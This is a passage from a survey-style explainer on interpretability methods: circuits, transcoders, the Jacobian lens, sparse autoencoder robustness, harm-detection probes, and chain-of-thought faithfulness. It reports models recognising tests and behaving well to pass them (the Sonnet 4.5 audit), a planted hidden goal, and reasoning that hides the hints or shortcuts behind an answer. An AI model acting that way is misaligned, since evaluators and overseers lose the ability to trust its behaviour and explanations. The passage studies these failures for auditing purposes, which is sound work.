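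One prompt contains a multiple-choice question about when Marx thought religion would disappear. Option C is that a socialist revolution would remove the need for capitalist ideology, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (", so the model only has to supply the letter. Each layer of the model has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one token's list of numbers to another's, and an MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's list separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its prediction from the final total. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each component directly raised or lowered the score of the correct letter.

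Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads and one MLP each, or 5,200 components. Of these, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. To check that these components mattered, the team ran the model on two questions with different correct letters and copied the activations of all 45 from the first run into the second. The second run then reproduced most of the model's accuracy on the first question. This technique, activation patching, is the standard way to test whether a component causes an output or merely accompanies it.

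In the circuit that the team proposes for such a question, many MLPs in the early and middle layers first write information at the positions of the four letters. In layer 24, a head attends from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct option and copies information about it to the final token. In later layers, a group that the team named "correct letter" heads uses that information to pick out the matching label among A, B, C and D, and copies the letter C towards the output. Other heads late in the network probably strengthen the signal. Some of the links in this diagram are untested hypotheses.

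This account would disappoint a student who asked "why C?" because it describes only how the model gets from a known answer to a letter. The researchers deliberately postponed the question of how the model knows what Marx wrote.

The team could not fully explain even the letter step. The correct letter heads seemed to identify "the Nth item in a list", and the team could compress the information they used for matching to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. If the heads encoded only an item's position, the compressed versions should have worked just as well with options labelled O, E, B and P. With random capitals, they recovered only a third to a half of the improvement in the model's predictions, so part of what they encode is specific to the letters A to D. The two components with the largest direct contributions also had a much smaller effect overall, and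 the team had no satisfying explanation for this. The team doesn't report how many hours it spent, but it calls the manual work "very labor intensive" and urges others to automate it.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are coarse units for a circuit diagram. One MLP contains thousands of neurons and does many unrelated jobs, so an arrow from one MLP to another explains little. Features would be better units, but a sparse autoencoder describes the activations before or after an MLP, not how the MLP turns one into the other.

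A transcoder fills this gap. It has the same two parts and nearly the same training loss as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the MLP's input and tries to predict the MLP's output:

$$h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}\,z + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})$$

Each feature has an input direction, which determines when it becomes active, and an output direction, which it adds to the running total. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also add to the MLP outputs of all later layers, so the model of the computation doesn't need a separate "antiviral" feature at every layer.

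In 2025 Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to build replacement models. They swapped every MLP in a language model for its transcoder version and kept the attention heads. To analyse one prompt, they first ran the original model and recorded its attention patterns, meaning how much each head drew on each token, and the factors by which it rescaled its activations. They held these fixed in the replacement and added a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoders got wrong. With attention and scaling fixed, each active feature influences later ones by simple addition. The influence of a source feature *s* on a later target feature *t* is

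$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} v_{\text{in},t}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\, v_{\text{out},s}^{\,\ell}$$

The source's activation is *z<sub>s</sub>*. For every layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads, the formula uses the matrix *J* to carry the source's output, *v*<sub>out</sub>, forward through the fixed attention heads, then measures how well the result matches the target's input direction, *v*<sub>in</sub>.

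Suppose that in the verapamil question, a Paxlovid feature has an activation of 2.0 and each unit adds 0.3 to the input of a feature for dangerous drug combinations, so the link between them is 0.6. The verapamil feature has an activation of 1.5 and adds 0.4 per unit, so its link is also 0.6. If the combination feature becomes active only when its input exceeds 1.0, neither drug feature can activate it alone, but together they contribute 1.2 and do. An analyst who sees the links and the threshold would learn that the warning depends on the pair, which the Shapley scores in the earlier example could not show.

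Repeating the calculation for all the active features yields an attribution graph, a network of links from the tokens of the prompt through intermediate features to the next token. The raw graph is usually far too large to read, so software removes weak links and analysts group related features before they try to describe the mechanism.

The replacement matches the original model's activations exactly on the prompt being studied only because the corrections guarantee it. When researchers used the transcoders throughout, without the original activations, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. This test used a fairly small model with 18 layers and text from the Pile, a large public collection. The disagreement gives a sense of how much computation the features miss. Barez and colleagues add that the tests used short texts like those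 in the transcoders' training data, and that the match tends to be better for factual recall and grammar than for arithmetic or complex reasoning.

### What makes large models harder

Training the transcoders is expensive. A full set for Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, took roughly 3,844 hours of computing on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors. A server with eight of them would need about 20 days. Researchers pay this cost once and can then analyse as many prompts as they like, but it rises steeply with the size of the model. For a model with *L* layers and *d* numbers per token, and a dictionary *e* times as wide, the number of parameters to train is

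$$N = \frac{e\,d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

For an 80-layer model with 8,192 numbers per token, a cross-layer transcoder with an expansion factor of 32 would need about 7.1 trillion parameters. That is about 100 times as many as Chinchilla, which also has 80 layers. Ordinary transcoders, which write only to their own layer, would cost much less to train but produce longer and more repetitive graphs.

Attention is a harder problem to solve with more resources. The replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why each head attended where it did. In the Chinchilla circuit, attention was the decisive step, because the correct letter heads work by attending to C and not to A, B or D. An attribution graph of the same answer could show the letter C travelling from its label to the output without showing why the heads selected that label. An analyst also can't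 safely use such a graph to predict how changing the prompt would affect the answer, because the real model would compute its attention afresh.

Longer texts take more work to explain. Every feature that is active on any token is a possible node in the graph, so a 500-token prompt with 100 active features per token in each of 40 layers has two million possible nodes. Each graph also covers only one token of the reply, so a patient who wants to know why a long answer ended in "no interaction" may need an account that spans many graphs.

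Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, are harder to analyze because they use a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many MLPs and a router sends each token to a few of them. A transcoder for such a layer would have to imitate the router as well as the experts. Analysts could record the router's choices and hold them fixed, as they do with attention, but then the graph would leave the routing unexplained too. Most of the published evidence on dictionaries comes from the Llama and Gemma families, and Barez and colleagues consider it an open question whether the findings carry over to other models.

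Researchers then have to work out what the features mean, because training produces directions without names. Nobody can review the evidence for millions of them by hand, so automated pipelines now collect the passages on which a feature is most active and have a language model infer what they have in common. This removes most of the manual labour, but a label that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, and a sensible label doesn't prove that the model uses the feature that way.

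Software now also does much of the search for circuits that Lieberum and colleagues did by hand. At a single token position, Chinchilla's 5,200 components have more than 13 million possible connections. ACDC, a method from 2023, removes connections one at a time and runs the model each time to check whether the behaviour survives. A later method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of every connection from two forward passes and one backward pass. It is faster because it uses gradients, but gradients are less reliable for estimating the effects of large changes.

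### Reading activations as words

A less demanding approach identifies only which words an activation makes the model likely to say, without mapping the whole computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies it to commercial models far newer than those of the 2024 dictionaries. The paper mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checks the main results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

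Their tool, the Jacobian lens, rests on the same kind of slope as the gradient methods for scoring inputs. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one token would alter the model's final activations at that token and at every later one. They averaged these slopes over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

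The method reads an activation by multiplying it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and applying the model's usual last step, which converts activations into scores for words. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effect of one particular prompt. The method doesn't require training a second network, and nobody has to label the results because each direction corresponds to a word from the start.

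In one experiment, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens produced "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". None of these words appeared in the model's output. In other cases, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection, which is an attempt to give the model instructions by hiding them in a document.

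The researchers also tested whether the words on the list cause what the model says. They asked it to think of a sport, found "Soccer" near the top of the list, and replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby". The model then named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the substituted word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment that split the model's full representation of each concept in two. The part that a few lens directions could express held only 6% to 7% of the variation, yet swapping that part alone succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest succeeded in 5%. A small share of the activity seems to control what the model can put into words. The paper compares this with how people can describe an image that comes to mind but have no access to the brain circuits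 that adjust their posture.

The lens gives only a partial explanation of the model. Its directions accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations in any layer, and readings from the first third of the layers were mostly noise. In its basic form, the lens can only detect concepts that fit in one token, so it could miss a drug name that the model splits into several tokens, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases.

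One experiment shows that a model can use information that never appears in the lens's readings. Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When it was asked for the next word, it answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but the lens never listed "adjective" or "adj" while the model read the passage. When it was asked which part of speech would come next, the term did appear. The model must have been sensitive to the grammar both times. An auditor who finds no trace of a concept with this lens therefore can't conclude that the concept played no part.

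Other tools describe activations in whole sentences. Developers fine-tune a language model to take in activations and answer questions about them, such as what the speaker intends. They usually use a copy of the model under study, which usually does this better than a different model. This suggests that the original already contains much of what the task requires. Language models can also investigate a model by choosing among probes, dictionaries and patching experiments, running them and revising their guesses. This saves much human time, but in one test cited by Barez and colleagues, language models with tools for reading activations did no better than those that just read the studied model's transcripts.

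### How much of a model the methods cover

Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. Even a successful circuit typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in the one behaviour it describes. This is partly because a model may have a second route to the same output, which takes over when a researcher disables the first. Large models also have an enormous number of behaviours, most of which nobody has tried to trace.

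The survey's claims about cross-layer transcoders are especially cautious. Larger ones seem to give more accurate reconstructions and more readable features, but few studies have examined this systematically, and it is still unclear how their accuracy changes in large models. The survey lists only a few applications beyond the original work, including a study of how a model decides which of two numbers is greater and another of how models represent different languages. It attributes the small number to the difficulty of training and using the method at scale.

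The survey sees false confidence as the practical danger. A safety team that examines 30% of a model's computation and finds no circuit for deception could have missed one in the other 70%. The survey therefore asks researchers to report how much they examined, for example by writing that they found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Even that wording overstates what is known, since there is no agreed method yet for measuring what share of a large model's computation an analysis has covered.

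## Testing whether extracted features are faithful and useful

A safety team that looks for signs of deception in a model's features usually examines a stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. If the stand-in produces the same outputs in a different way, the team can describe the stand-in's features correctly and still be wrong about the model. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

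### Same output, different route

Suppose a network should warn only when a question mentions both verapamil and Paxlovid. Let *a* be 1 if the question mentions verapamil and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* do the same for Paxlovid. Two networks could compute the strength of the warning like this:

$$f(a,b) = \max(0,\; a+b-1), \qquad g(a,b) = ab$$

Both *f* and *g* give 1 when the question names both drugs and 0 in the other three cases, so an engineer who tried all four would find no difference. But if a question only hints at each drug, so that *a* and *b* are both 0.5, *f* gives 0 and *g* gives 0.25. An engineer who studied *f* as a stand-in for *g* would wrongly conclude that the model ignores faint hints.

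The model may therefore have mechanisms that the stand-in lacks, and vice versa. Engineers can correct the stand-in's errors on any single prompt, as in Anthropic's attribution graphs. Ladner and Althoff (2026) object in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that such corrections partly defeat the purpose of the stand-in, which is to copy the model's real mechanism. They tested how slight changes to the input affect the stand-in.

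### Synonyms and the top 20 features

Ladner and Althoff used published autoencoders and transcoders for five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The largest has 2.6 billion parameters. For each test sentence, they picked an ambiguous word and changed the text before it. They made minor changes by replacing one word with a synonym, medium changes by replacing every content word, and major changes by having a language model rephrase the sentence.

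They then compared the 20 most active features before and after, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of 20 share *s* features, then

$$J = \frac{s}{40 - s}$$

so 1 means identical lists and 0.33 means that 10 of the 20 features survived. The table gives the average over each model's layers, with the worst layer in brackets.

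| Model | Stand-in | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 (0.27) | 0.13 (0.05) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 (0.70) | 0.54 (0.38) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 (0.62) | 0.54 (0.33) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 (0.46) | 0.31 (0.20) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 (0.55) | 0.44 (0.30) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 (0.47) | 0.38 (0.20) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 (0.54) | 0.42 (0.33) |
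| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 (0.56) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 (0.37) | 0.20 (0.12) |

The paper's largest drops, 73% and 95%, come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder. Gemma 2's autoencoder did much better, keeping about 14 of its 20 features on average even after a major change.

To get these numbers, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations for all the rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around them. Software then searched the box for the point where the feature list changed most. If one rewording gives the activations (1, 5) and another gives (3, 2), the box also contains (3, 5), which neither sentence produced. Real paraphrases may therefore disturb the features less than the table suggests. But the search can also miss the worst point in the box, where the overlap would be even lower.

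The paper's main example has the same weakness. An auditor reads the features for "culture" in a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the top eight concern biology, including mould growth and cell processes. Ladner and Althoff then change "someone" to "somebody". A search of the resulting box found a point where all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight, which could lead an auditor to approve the request. But they don't show that these features drop out for the actual sentence with "somebody". The other four features on the original list included "copyright / licensing" and "data structures", so the auditor's reading was already fairly muddled before the change.

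### Proving a limit on the error

Overlap is also a poor test of faithfulness. A stand-in that displayed the same harmless features for every input would score a perfect 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured how far the stand-in's output can stray from the model's. For a transcoder, they looked for the smallest δ such that

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in the box}$$

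The left side is the largest gap in any single number of the output. For an autoencoder, this is the gap between the rebuilt activations and the originals. Searching for points with large gaps gives a lower bound on the worst gap, and verification software proves an upper bound. This appears to be the first formal guarantee of its kind for language models.

For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the proven limit was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that altered inputs caused in the model's own activations. Both limits rose in later layers, so the software's conservative estimates can't explain the whole increase. Ladner and Althoff doubt that the later layers of these stand-ins can be meaningfully interpreted at all.

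They then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder for layer 6, penalising errors across the whole box instead of only at the original sentence. The proven limit fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74.4 to 13.9, which leaves a shorter list to read. But retraining made the autoencoder slightly worse at rebuilding the original sentences, and in the smallest fixed-size box they tried, the median limit rose from 11.0 to 30.4.

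Even after retraining, the software could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. The model itself may be part of the cause, since its next-token prediction changed on 21% of the minor paraphrases. If the model's computation changes, the features of a faithful stand-in should change too. This is still a practical problem for auditors, because rewording a request without changing its meaning can make the features that should flag it disappear.

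Each of these guarantees covers one layer. Ladner and Althoff hope to link them into a guarantee for a whole model, but the regions they can handle are still too small to do this.

### Random networks and random seeds

A feature can look meaningful for reasons that have little to do with what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues showed this problem in saliency maps by randomising a classifier's weights. Ladner and Althoff cite a similar 2026 study of autoencoders, which got similar readability scores whether they were trained on real language models or on random, untrained ones. This can happen because even an untrained network gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so a feature can respond reliably to "bank" although the network has learned nothing about banks.

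The standard readability score is also easy to inflate because it weights all features equally, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. A dictionary could score well if nearly all its features detected rare word pairs, even if the activations were rebuilt mostly from a few unreadable features that were active all the time. The researchers recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

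Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so researchers can't count how many an autoencoder finds. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead built artificial data from features they chose. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. That is a poor result, though real activations may be easier or harder than this artificial data.

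Autoencoder training also starts from random numbers, and another study cited by Ladner and Althoff found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Two auditors could therefore use equally good autoencoders on the same model and disagree about whether it has a feature for deception. Smith and colleagues doubt that current autoencoders find a model's true concepts, and they are unsure whether a true set of concepts exists.

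### A detector for harmful requests

An imperfect dictionary could still be useful. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, they should already do something that simpler tools cannot. The team tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training).

The simple competitor was a linear probe. Engineers collect the model's activations on labelled examples and fit one weight to each number, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The sparse version does the same with only *k* features from an autoencoder:

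$$s_{\text{probe}} = w^{\top}h + b, \qquad s_{\text{sparse}} = \sum_{i \in K} w_i z_i + b, \quad |K| = k$$

Here *h* is the model's activation, *z* holds the autoencoder's features, and *K* is the set of chosen features. The team expected the sparse version to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to learn accidental patterns.

The detectors were trained on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a harmful text.

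On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one, and 0.5 is guessing. Detectors that used a single feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, the sparse detector matched the probe on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

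Part of the trouble was that the autoencoder apparently discarded details that matter for recognising harmful intent. When the team fitted a linear probe to the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoder, the probe's score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts but by less than 0.001 on the training set. Other possible reasons are that "harmful intent" does not break down into a few simple concepts, or that the dictionary represents misleading patterns as neatly as real ones.

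The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the best features for separating the two groups seemed to detect question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have learned to spot punctuation. The team cleaned the data before the final comparison, so the winning probe also benefited from the autoencoders.

Even this success may not require an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a comparison across many datasets, reports that simpler methods gave similar results at finding misleading patterns and low-quality data. Autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues mention a partial exception from a study of prompts about biological misuse, where autoencoder features had a slight advantage when the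 detector used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. But researchers at Apollo Research found that linear probes were better at detecting deception.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving lower priority to work on autoencoders. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes". A company can use a probe to detect prompts that resemble earlier harmful ones, which is useful for monitoring. But a probe doesn't show the reason for its result, so in that respect it is closer to a confidence estimate than to an explanation.

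### What audits found with access to the internals

The strongest practical example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's usual tests measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

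Anthropic's researchers used a steering vector to weaken this recognition. They compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction, *v*, that represents awareness of being tested, and subtracted some of it while the model worked:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

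The behavioural tests alone had been falsely reassuring. The true rate may also differ from 8%, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests and changing activations can have side effects. Google DeepMind considers ruling out these side effects a core difficulty of the method. Behavioural researchers could try to build tests too realistic for the model to recognise, although that gets harder as models improve.

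The audit supports access to a model's internals more strongly than it supports feature dictionaries, because autoencoders did not beat the steering vector, which needed only one pair of prompts. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used the case to argue for trying simple methods first.

Nobody knows what there is to find when auditing a released model, but researchers can plant a fault in a model and test whether auditors find it. Google DeepMind cites an exercise in which Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams of other researchers to discover it. Three teams succeeded, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to expose the goal, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

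Behavioural tests were not enough for that team, although a team with more time or better questions might have succeeded. The winners could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the autoencoders added. An outside auditor would rarely have access to the training data or the autoencoders.

### The dispute over what interpretability is for

These results led Google DeepMind's team to give up its aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, and later judged that it had learned little from this work. Nobody knew what a smaller but non-zero error meant in practice. The team now wants to test every project on a task with a measurable result, such as discovering a planted goal or predicting which prompt change will stop a behaviour. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*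 (Orgad, Barez et al.) proposes a similar standard, judging findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible.

Tasks of this kind can mislead too. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that think "I should lie now". It would score very well on a careless test but miss a model that deceives strategically. Researchers have to keep checking that success on the task is still evidence of progress on the problem they care about.

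Gao (2025), an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the larger aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares practical methods to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each value gives a little information and may mislead, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects advanced systems to differ a lot from today's. If engineers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

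Gao thinks his side can also measure its progress, by removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, for one simple behaviour. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trained specially to be simple. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He takes this as a sign of how much room there is for progress, but a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the goal is out of reach.

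One reader, replying to Gao, questions what "full understanding" could mean. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. If the goal is only to answer any particular question, given enough time, the researcher still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires knowing the whole model. If a well-supported but incomplete answer is enough, the ambitious programme starts to look like the pragmatic one.

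The best response in that discussion is about companies acting on the signals they find. Suppose a probe detects deception and engineers keep changing the model until the probe no longer detects it. They may have removed the deception, or they may have taught the model to represent it in a form the probe can't read. Fuller understanding might let them find and fix the cause. This is a good reason to want that understanding, but it doesn't make that understanding any more achievable.

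Other critics would cut back the mechanistic programme as a whole. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares language models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. A large model's weights can take up terabytes. The essay argues that if a paragraph of less than a kilobyte could capture what the model does, engineers could have built something far smaller in the first place. A short account must leave out rare cases, and dangerous failures are often among them.

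This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weaker against an explanation of one behaviour, because the reason for a single warning about verapamil may be quite simple even if the model is not. The essay also treats it as an unproven assumption that the model contains human-readable processes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, takes the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. The paper presents this as a hypothesis. The results on random baselines and seeds suggest that autoencoders, at least, do not yet extract such explanations reliably.

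The essay's harshest claim is that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That claim relies partly on saliency maps, which don't attempt to explain a model's mechanism, and it appeared before the Sonnet 4.5 audit. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds with examples of interpretability leading to better technology. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new attribution method to find a leading image classifier, and the later discovery of a common circuit in language models helped others design better architectures. These are real benefits to people building AI systems, but they don't show that anyone can audit one.

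The critics still recommend studying a model's internals, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, which engineers can detect, strengthen or suppress without tracing a circuit. The steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit was a tool of this kind, so both the critics and Google DeepMind's pragmatists can cite its success as evidence for their approaches.

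## Explanations that models write about themselves

A patient who doubts a chatbot's answer about verapamil and Paxlovid can ask it, "Why did you say that?" She needs no special software and will get a fluent reply within seconds. The model produces this reply the same way it produced the answer, by predicting tokens from the conversation, which now includes her question. Training has made it good at writing text that looks like an explanation, whether or not the text matches how it computed the answer.

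### Why a self-explanation is another output

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that what a model writes about its own output is not an explanation in the usual sense. He contrasts this text with LIME and SHAP scores, which at least come from running the model. A real explanation would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind the output. If the model can't access that information while it writes, its text can't reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't change this. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

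His example of the harm is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic researchers, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of the active features worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and others did more ordinary calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, and left out the lookup table.

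The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the premise about access to the earlier computation. While a model writes an explanation, its attention heads draw on the activations for earlier tokens, including the tokens of the answer. Some information about the earlier computation is therefore available to the model, and only experiments can show whether the model uses it.

Barez and colleagues make three arguments for demanding more of a model's explanations than of a person's, even though people also give reasons that did not drive their choices. First, in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents. Second, training can separate a model's stated reasons from its real ones, which doesn't normally happen to people. Third, researchers are allowed to inspect a model's activations, but they have no general right to inspect someone's thoughts.

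A listener may assume that someone who opens an account with words like these has looked inward. People who give such accounts are sometimes wrong and sometimes right, and the same could be true of models.

Sarkar still sees uses for the text. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does far more than how the model came up with it. A paragraph on how the liver breaks down the patient's two drugs is also useful, because a pharmacist can check it against a reference book. He suggests that chatbots label such text as arguments for and against the answer, and state that it does not explain their behaviour.

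### Reasoning written before the answer

A chain of thought is more likely to explain an answer than an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and it becomes part of the input. The answer might still not depend on it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by damaging a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changed.

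In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two and chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead, so the written reasoning clearly affected its answer.

Writing out the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The team also tried replacing the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, and rewording it, which did little harm. The benefit therefore didn't seem to come from extra computing time alone or from information hidden in the choice of words. Later studies cited by Barez and colleagues found that suitably trained models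 can benefit from meaningless filler, so the result with dots may not hold for every model.

A model's written reasoning can also influence its answer and still leave out some of the work. For example, a model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct value of 13 cm two lines later without mentioning the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

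### The hint experiment

Damaging the reasoning can't reveal a cause that the reasoning never mentioned. Researchers therefore plant a cause themselves and look for it in the text:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
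3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to C.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If *I* is the set of cases in which the answer changed to the hinted option, and *M* is the set in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint, the result is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{|I \cap M|}{|I|}$$

In an early experiment from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts whose example questions always had the right option in the same position, which led the models to favour that position on new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, according to Barez and colleagues, and the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

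Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In a related experiment, models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, learned to exploit hints more often. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five kinds that add text to the prompt led models to switch to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

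How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They did so in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was presented as the option they had chosen in an earlier conversation. Another study he cites found a wider gap in DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

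These percentages are much less reliable than they look. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in another study from 2025 and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, his judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. A second method of judging his 10,276 cases, which started with a keyword search, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. He also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the answers may have changed by chance, and not mentioning a hint that had no effect shouldn't count against a model.

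*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look at option C again and find a chemical argument that settles the matter. That argument did produce the answer, although the account is incomplete. Barez and colleagues accept that the test can overstate unfaithfulness, but they still consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. An auditor who wants to know whether outside opinions sway a medical chatbot needs its explanations to mention those opinions.

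### Contradictions on ordinary questions

Few users plant misleading hints in their own questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in questions without such hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, ten times each. In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs and reasoned correctly about the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

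The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

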